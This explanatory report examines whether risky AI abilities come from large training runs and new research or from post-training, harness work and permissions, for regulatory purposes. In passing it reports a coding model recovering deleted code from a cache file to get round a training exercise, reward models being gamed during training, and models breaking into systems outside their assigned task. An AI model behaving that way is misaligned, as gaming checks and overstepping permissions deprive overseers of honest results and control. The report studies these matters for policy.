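# Engineering Integration and Research Novelty as Sources of Risky AI Capability

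## The question, and the stages by which a model becomes a product

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To turn it into a product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, developers train it further and then connect it to ordinary software that lets it search the web, run programs or change files. Some of these products have abilities that could do serious harm if someone misuses them or if the product itself goes wrong.

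People disagree about where risky AI abilities come from. Some attribute them to new research and ever larger training runs. Others think a good part of them comes from integration, which means tuning, combining and connecting existing methods and components. The answer matters for oversight because a government can regulate training runs, published research, finished products or the companies that make them, and rules aimed at the wrong target will miss the danger.

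### One system, from training run to release

Composer 2 is a model for writing software. Cursor released it in March 2026 inside its code editor, which the company has since renamed Grok Build. The model is a convenient example because two companies built it, one after the other, and each has described its part.

The first part took place at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, whose Kimi Team describes the pre-training (the first large training run) in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The team started from an earlier model, Kimi K2, which had learned from 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. They trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, and then on another 0.7 trillion that included long documents and videos. The network has 1.04 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights, but uses only 32 billion of them on any one token. By the usual rule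 of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 32 billion × 30.7 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge of language, code and images, but does not make it a finished assistant. For instance, the Kimi Team notes that networks fresh from pre-training do not naturally use tools on images.

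Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Under their assumptions for Nvidia's H800 chip (a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, of which a run achieves 15 to 35%, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), Moonshot's pre-training run alone would have cost between $7 million and $33 million. *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that when a figure of $4.6 million circulated for a related model, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that it was not official and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research and experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 10 to 23% of research computing budgets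 at the three companies they could examine, which did not include Moonshot.

All training after that first run is post-training. Moonshot did some itself, partly by fine-tuning on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. It then published the weights. Cursor compared candidate models, chose Moonshot's, and trained it further in two steps, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes. The first step used mostly code. Cursor calls it "continued pretraining", but it is post-training because it starts from a model that another company had already finished. The second step was reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks, with a third company, Fireworks AI, running the model to produce the attempts.

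Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If he was counting operations, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25, three times Moonshot's total. At the H800 rates above, that would cost $20 million to $100 million. The true cost could fall outside this range. Cursor used newer chips at lower numerical precision, which reduces the cost of each operation, but reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more of the time, which increases it.

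Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor built this test from its engineers' real sessions, and Composer 2 had trained in the same software that ran it, so the test probably favors Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug-fixing, Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7% for Composer 2, but Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0%.

One possible reason for the gap between those two scores for the same weights is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the loop in its simplest form. The software passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action that the model's output calls for, feeds back the result, and repeats. A model that takes a series of actions towards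 a goal inside such a loop is an agent. Composer 2's harness lets it read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web.

Cursor's engineers do this work, and it looks like ordinary software development. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, report spending weeks fitting the harness to each new model, mostly through many small improvements. For example, OpenAI's models learned in training to edit files with patches, while Anthropic's learned to replace one string of text with another. Each can use the other's tool but makes more mistakes with it, so Cursor gives each model the tool it was trained on. The up-front cost is mainly salaries, but a fuller harness can also cost more to run. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which a single agent produced a broken computer game for $9, while the same model, in a fuller harness with several agents,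 produced a working one for $200.

The next stage is setting permissions, which the customer does. Cursor's *Run Modes* documentation recommends a setting in which commands on an approved list run at once, others run in a sandbox (a sealed-off area with limited access to files and the network) where possible, and a second, smaller model judges the rest. Another setting, Run Everything, allows every action with no sandbox and no check. An employer's administrator can restrict the choice. Changing the setting is free and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it determines whether a mistaken command waits for a human or runs without one.

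Release is the last stage, and it multiplies the number of users. It happened twice in this case, once when Moonshot put its weights online and again when Cursor began selling Composer 2. After release, each use adds to the costs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists prices for Composer 2's successor of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after users spotted traces of it. Moonshot then said, in a statement that Willison (2026) preserved, that Cursor had access through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. More than one company thus contributed to the deployed system that customers get, meaning the model together with its harness, instructions, permissions, safeguards and users.

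### Ability, access and tendency

These stages change different kinds of thing, and *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, provides terms to distinguish them. A system's "affordances" are the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, such as an internet connection. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. In the paper's example, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could use a web browser to find a calculator. Connecting a system to the internet doesn't change its absolute capabilities, but it expands its contextual and reachable capabilities.

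Ability and access are harder to separate in practice. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that a model with no hacking ability might gain some if its instructions contained the manual for a hacking tool. So harness work can add ability as well as access, and one change can add both. A browser, for example, raises a model's scores on research tasks and also lets it reach other people's computers.

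A system's tendencies are distinct from its abilities. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor had it rebuild features that had been deleted from working programs, and rewarded it when the tests passed. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function signature from it. The model has a useful ability to reverse-engineer file formats, and using that ability to get around the exercise is a tendency. Sharkey and colleagues call tendencies "propensities", and illustrate them with chatbots that usually refuse to write harmful text but will write it once a user finds the right trick. Tendencies can also change with the harness. Gertler and colleagues relay a result from OpenAI, whose models' measured propensity to break into systems outside their assigned task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and instructions, compared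 with a research set-up. That figure comes from one evaluation and is not a general multiplier.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a working list of the minority of abilities that concern a safety regulator. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and affordances, such as access to tools, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A capability is safety-relevant, then, if more of it would make a harm of this order more likely or more severe. Programming skill is a borderline case. Fixing a retry loop endangers nobody, but finding a flaw to repair it is close to finding one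 to exploit it, so a higher score on a coding test is at best indirect evidence about danger.

### Two contrasts that people run together

Asking whether an improvement came from research or engineering raises two questions. The first is whether the method is new, or a known method applied at a larger scale or in a new combination. The second is whether the improvement comes during the large training run or after it. Work on Kimi and Composer includes both new and known methods, each used both during the run and after it. Equating research with the training run and engineering with later product work therefore conflates the two questions.

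| | New method | Known method |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the large training run** | MuonClip, Moonshot's new version of an existing optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) | A larger run of an existing recipe, such as the model Cursor is training from scratch with ten times the total compute |
| **After it** | Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, Moonshot's way of training a model to divide a task among several agents | Cursor's habit of giving each model the file-editing tool it trained with |

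The top right-hand cell causes most of the confusion. A larger run of a known recipe is engineering, because the builders' work is to find more chips and data and keep a huge computing job running. Yet it takes place entirely inside the training run. Cursor and its partner SpaceXAI say that their new model will use their "combined data and training techniques", and to the extent that those techniques are old ones, any large gain in ability will come from both engineering and scale. People who credit AI progress to engineering may therefore be describing the same event as people who credit it to bigger training runs.

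Real runs also mix the columns. *Kimi K2* (2025) pairs the Kimi Team's new optimizer with an architecture similar to that of an existing model, DeepSeek-V3. The work done after the large run can be substantial, and if Robinson's fraction is right, it was the larger part of the work on Composer 2.

### Three claims, and the rules they would undermine

Each contrast yields a claim about where danger comes from. The timing claim is that most safety-relevant capability gains arrive after the large training run, in the bottom row of the table. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* was an early statement of this idea. It measured a technique's benefit as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report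 2026 described improvements as coming increasingly from post-training.

If the timing claim is true, it weakens rules that attach to training runs, including any compute threshold, a legal line stated in training compute above which a developer has extra duties. An inspector at the end of the run would examine something much less capable than the eventual product, and the rule might not cover the company that adds the remaining capability. How much this weakens the rules depends on how much compute the later gains require. A regulator could in principle count post-training on Cursor's scale towards the threshold, but could not catch a few weeks of harness work that way, because there are hardly any operations to count. Epoch AI, which was considering gains that need little compute, put the one-time cost of the techniques it surveyed at under a tenth of the cost of pre-training, and often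 under a thousandth. It concluded that regulation could no longer focus only on those who own large amounts of computing power.

The novelty claim is that most such gains come from known methods, regardless of when they are applied (the right-hand column). It is an argument against publication controls, since keeping the next discovery out of print does little if the methods already in print are enough. The claim does not weaken the case for rules on training runs, and may even strengthen it, because those rules are meant to catch a known recipe used at ten times the scale. Even if the novelty claim were false, publication controls would be only partly effective. Denain and Wu list other ways in which trailing companies learn what works, including rumour, training on a leading model's outputs, and knowing that something is possible.

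The access claim is that harm depends more on what a system is connected to and permitted to do than on what its model can do. It is not in the table because the table sorts sources of ability, not harm. The claim is a problem for any rule that considers only the model. Composer 2 has the same weights in a sandbox as in Run Everything, so an audit of the weights cannot distinguish the two. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that the single model is a poor target for regulation now that powerful systems combine several models with other software and hardware. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors review any proposal to widen a system's affordances.

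Ability and access combine somewhat like numbers multiplied together, so it makes little sense to ask which one the harm from a single system "depends more" on. A very capable model with no connections to other systems can do little damage except through the people who read its output, and a weak model with broad access to a company's servers can still delete the wrong database. The testable version of the claim is that, among systems people actually use, differences in access account for more of the variation in harm than differences between models do.

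## What larger training runs and new research methods contribute

The best-known argument that scale matters most is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern across decades of research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. Simpler methods based on search or learning later did better, because they could use far more computing power. Computing kept getting cheaper, so the methods that could use more of it kept improving.

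Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes a similar view of current systems. It calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", although it also counts new algorithms and data as important. Company spending is consistent with this view. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Training runs account for only part of that spending.

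Sutton's argument still leaves plenty for research to do, because many methods stop improving when they get more computing power, and somebody has to find the ones that keep improving. Several groups have tried to estimate how much of the progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

### Effective compute

Most of these measurements use a quantity called effective compute:

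effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which a method reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance, compared with an older method. If a new run uses ten times as many operations as the last one, and its methods need a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute has grown 30-fold.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better pre-training methods helped as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms, which are 6 for compute and 4.3 for methods. Compute therefore accounts for about 58%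 of the growth and methods for about 42%.

Nobody observed the 22,000 directly. Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 models on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text, and fitted a formula to them:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and A, B, α and β are constants. The effective quantities are the model's actual size and number of training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. Any improvement that size and data cannot explain is therefore attributed to better methods. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

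The interval is wide partly because newer methods and larger budgets arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The estimate also includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this kind of progress as needing less training compute "through better algorithms or data", and calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

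### A few large changes and many small ones

Experiments can separate the effects of methods that were adopted together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with ablations, in which they put the older version of one component back into a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, normalization, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and methods for tracking word order. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before 2017, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

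That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they trained networks of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and they extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Later refinements to the transformer gave much the same advantage at every size.

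They also calculated the effect of a change in scaling recipe. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger networks. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in work known by the name of their model Chinchilla, that parameters and training data should grow equally. This correction, too, matters more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all of the changes to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023:

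| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the measured gain. At 10^16 operations, the whole decade of better methods might yield only a 20-fold gain, so developers with small budgets got much less from the same published research.

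The 352 figure deserves some suspicion. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, against the 1.04 trillion of Kimi K2.5, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope of a fitted line into a large one. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. The researchers' total is also lower than Ho's by a factor of 6.5, which could come from that slope, from data, or from many small methods that they didn't test. Data is the largest omission, since they ran no experiments on it. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. They also cite a September 2026 argument by Patel and Han that pre-training progress now comes mostly from data.

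Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, looks at the same history and credits small improvements "in a hundred different directions". He points out that a current open model still consists of the three kinds of component in the 2017 transformer paper, with almost every detail changed. He and Gundlach and colleagues disagree less than it seems, because they start from different places. The transformer's contribution is far larger than everything else when gains are measured from the LSTM, but the whole gain from the transformer up to 2023 is roughly tenfold (3.7 × 2.6), and smaller changes account for a good part of it. The operation count may also barely reflect some useful changes, such as methods that make training more stable or run the same operations in less time.

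Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold over the six years after the transformer arrived in 2017. Better methods multiplied effective compute by about 10 in that period, or by about 60 if the whole unexplained factor of 6.5 is real and belongs to those years. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the growth in effective compute from 2017 to 2023.

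### Compute and company secrets

Leading companies may also know things that aren't in the published literature. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for evidence of this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. A regression split each model's score into the effect of training compute, progress shared by all developers, an advantage specific to the company, and a remainder specific to the model.

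The best models from the start and end of the period were Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between them, scores rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and compute rose about 5,000-fold. On the log-odds scale that the regression uses, the gain was 2.5 points. Compute contributed 2.9 points, more than the entire gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and company advantage added 0.3, while the model-specific remainder subtracted 1.3.

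Because the contribution credited to compute is larger than the total, the −1.3 remainder deserves a closer look. It could mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size, or that compute helps less at the top of the range than the regression assumes. In the second case, the formula overstates the contribution of scale, and the negative remainder offsets the excess. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the larger models of major developers, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute dropped from 0.79 to 0.47. At 0.47, compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or roughly 70%. That is still the largest share, but it leaves more room for methods than the 80–90% in the paper's abstract.

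The compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are estimates by outsiders, but scaling remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues left those estimates out. They also excluded reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI finds that its index of frontier ability has risen faster since reasoning models arrived, so the result may not apply to current models.

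Below the frontier, methods matter far more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally. The most efficient company needed about 60 times less compute than small developers for the same result. Efficiency varied 41-fold between a single company's better and worse models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls even faster, by 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one summarizes the data.

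Some of this reduction depends on compute used earlier to train a larger model. The small model at the end of the 50-fold decline is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron appears to count only the imitation training, not the much larger amount of compute used to train the original.

A company-specific advantage is also different from a scientific discovery. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and "engineering excellence" as possible ingredients of such an advantage. Their regression can separate compute from know-how, but it cannot distinguish among these ingredients or show whether the know-how was new.

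### Research or engineering?

The novelty claim holds that most capability gains come from known methods, and how well it holds up depends heavily on what counts as new. The transformer is the hardest case. No one had built one before 2017, so in the ordinary sense it was a discovery, and research accounts for at least 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But three of its main parts, attention, residual connections and layer normalization, were already in use. The new step was to stop reading one token at a time and rely on attention alone. If every new combination of known parts counts as integration, the transformer was engineering. That definition would make the novelty claim true of nearly everything in the field, so the claim could not guide policy.

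Better scaling recipes are hard to classify as either engineering or research. Finding the Chinchilla ratio of model size to training data took careful experiments and produced a well-known research paper, but applying it only requires training a smaller network on more text. Data work is even harder to classify. Filtering text and adjusting the mixture are routine, but companies keep their recipes private, so outsiders can't tell whether a gain came from a new technique or from more patient use of old ones.

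A more useful test is whether a competent team could have achieved the gain with methods that were public when it started work. By that test, the transformer was new in 2017 but publicly known soon after. Its estimated advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 compute to 352-fold at 2023 compute, although the two figures don't refer to exactly the same transformer. This growth required no further discovery about the architecture. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would be ineffective without limits on compute. The transformer's history fits that view, since larger runs gained more from an algorithm that was already public.

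Evidence from pre-training between 2017 and 2023 supports the novelty claim fairly well. Additional compute supplied most of the growth in effective compute, and some of the rest came from methods that were already public when developers adopted them. The claim is poorly supported over the longer period from 2012, because a single architecture accounts for so much of the growth.

Even the favorable result might not apply to a model's ability to attack a network or design a pathogen, because these studies measure text prediction and performance on exam questions. The studies also count some research as scale. Training with 5,000 times the compute required new ways to split one model across many chips, but these techniques don't reduce the number of operations, so the studies attribute their contribution to compute.

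### Where Mythos Preview's gain came from

Outsiders can learn little about what caused a particular jump in capability. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Earlier Claude models had improved along a steady trend, and Mythos Preview scored above it.

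In the system card, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic considers whether AI help with research caused the jump. It says the gains it can identify are "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Mythos #3*), and that it interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It calls these interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because "the details of the advance are research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more detail.

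Anthropic was answering a question about humans and machines, not one about research and scale. "Human research" could mean a new training method, a better dataset or a long period of tuning, and it is unclear from the quoted passage whether the advance came before or after the end of pre-training. Even so, the passage is the best recent evidence against the novelty claim, because a developer attributes a safety-relevant gain to research and considers the details valuable enough to keep secret.

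Mowshowitz's own explanation is that Anthropic worked out how to train a larger model usefully. Mythos Preview is bigger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and its tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6, although price is only a loose guide to size. If he is right, it makes little sense to divide the credit between the method and the larger run into percentages, because the larger run might have been wasted without the method, which might itself have looked unremarkable in a smaller run. Similarly, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM looked modest in small networks.

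It is also unclear how much of a jump there was to explain. Ramez Naam compared Anthropic's models with those of other companies and concluded that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, while the field as a whole had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt disputes that this comparison is meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks it is meaningful, but that the right standard is Claude's own trend. If Naam is right, OpenAI may already have been using some of the methods that were new to Anthropic. Such private knowledge makes it hard to sort methods into new and known, because a technique can be routine at one company and undiscovered at another.

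### The falling cost of a given score

Progress can also be measured by price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

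It is tempting to read this as a measure of research progress. But the cost of answering a question has several parts:

cost per question = tokens per question × (computing cost per token + seller's margin)

Cheaper chips, software that keeps chips busier, and small models that have learned from large ones all reduce the computing cost. Better training can reduce the number of tokens. Competition reduces the margin, which is negative when a company sells at a loss. New research may affect some of these factors but has little to do with others, and the price reflects only their combined effect. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new level of ability until rivals catch up, which would mean that pricing explains part of the early fall.

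Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove some of these causes by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. They attribute the remaining change, about threefold a year, to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with Ho's halving time of eight months and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes that the three agree closely. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running one. A small model that imitates a large one can be very cheap to run even if the two were expensive to train. The threefold figure also includes gains from applying old methods more thoroughly.

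Other ways of measuring price give quite different results. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked posted prices across 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by about half in a year, far less than 13-fold. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. Zhu's index was also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but considerably changed the measured rate of price decline.

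The fall in price matters for safety whatever its cause. If the price of using a dangerous ability fell 13-fold a year, a task that cost $1,000 would cost about $6 after two years. Mertens and colleagues warn that efficient small models reduce costs for malicious users too, though not necessarily for the most advanced abilities, which still appear first in the largest and most expensive models.

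## What further training of an existing model adds

The studies of pre-training leave out much of what has happened since late 2024, when developers began putting far more computing power into post-training. Most of that power goes into reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on worked examples.

### How the two methods work

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pre-training, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Developers collect prompts and pair each with a good response. The model predicts the response one token at a time, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make that response more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned to follow instructions from about 13,000 human demonstrations. Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly 0.1% of the compute used in pre-training.

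Reinforcement learning doesn't need model answers, but it does need tasks and a way to score attempts at them. For InstructGPT, the scores came from a second model that had learned to predict which responses people would prefer, and this stage took about 0.2% of pre-training compute. Scoring is simpler when a task has a definite answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure for a model called R1-Zero, which repeated these steps 10,400 times:

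1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.
2. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
3. The program compared each answer with the others to the same question, using the formula: advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.
4. The optimizer made the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative one less probable, within limits on how far the model could drift.

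Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every answer gets the average score and the question provides no signal. LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a filter that discards such groups of answers. The method works only on questions the model already gets right some of the time, which matters later for the argument about whether the method can create new abilities.

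Scoring is also where the method tends to go wrong. DeepSeek used learned preference scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training its R1 model, because with more steps the model could find ways to raise its score without giving better answers.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain, which Tom Davidson and colleagues defined in the 2023 Epoch AI survey, puts these improvements on a common scale. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C, and training a model to reach that higher score without the technique would take an estimated compute C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

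One of the survey's examples concerns the GPT-Neo family of open models. Researchers had a model write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to see which ones worked, and fine-tuned on those. After this training, a model with 125 million parameters improved by more than the difference between it and the untuned 2.7-billion-parameter model. Both had trained on the same text, so their compute was proportional to their size:

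gain > 2.7 billion ÷ 125 million ≈ 22

The fine-tuning data was about 100 million tokens, compared with 260 billion in pre-training, so the extra training used about 0.04% as much compute. The test setup makes the result look better, because the untuned models had no fine-tuning for code and each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

Two of the five types of technique in the survey, prompting and scaffolding (harness work), do not change the model's weights. Its term "post-training enhancements" therefore covers more than post-training.

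| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80× |
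| Choosing among solutions | Better training and selection for thousands of candidate programs | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on puzzles that the model wrote | over 22 | 0.04% | 1× |

Most of the techniques produced gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training. These early figures come from other researchers' published results on models that are now obsolete, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure.

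The gains also depend on the task. The model that learned to use tools gained more than 20-fold on factual and arithmetic questions but nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT gained more than 3,900-fold when people judged how well it followed instructions, which is what its training had rewarded, but it gained nothing on many standard language tests.

The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. The programming example in the table combined six changes. Adding them one at a time raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, though three of the six lowered the score slightly. A very high figure can also result from a poor comparison. If a larger model barely does better on a test, any technique that helps appears to be worth an enormous amount of compute. One formula in the survey gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority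 voting on a mathematics test, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI describes o1's training as fine-tuning on written-out reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. To estimate the gain from this training, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the compute of OpenAI's ordinary models to their test scores. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute actually used. For other models and tests, the gains were equivalent to using between 1 and 100 times as much compute, with a central estimate of about 10.

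Only part of that gain comes from the changed weights. Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and every user pays for the extra tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without this extended thinking, which increases its output 10- to 20-fold. Epoch AI compared the two modes and estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. To make this estimate, it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its predecessor plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

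Reasoning training helped on most of the tests that Epoch AI tracks, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. If ease of checking is the reason, this training should improve hacking more than work with pathogens, because software can confirm within seconds that an exploit worked, while checking the result of a laboratory procedure takes much longer.

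OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published much more about R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning with no worked examples. During that training, the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, so the higher limit may explain some of that change.

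R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on selected answers, and then applied a second round of reinforcement learning.

All this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes training the base model and trial runs on a smaller model. R1-Zero used 101,000 of those chip-hours, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training compute. That implies about 2.7 million chip-hours for the base model, or $5.3 million at the same price.

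Before DeepSeek released these numbers, Epoch AI had relayed an estimate of 6 × 10^23 operations, about $1 million and a fifth of the cost of pre-training. That estimate now looks too high, because the 142,000 chip-hours used to train R1-Zero and R1 could supply at most about 5 × 10^23 operations at the H800's peak rate. The chips can run faster at lower precision, but reinforcement learning rarely gets close to the peak.

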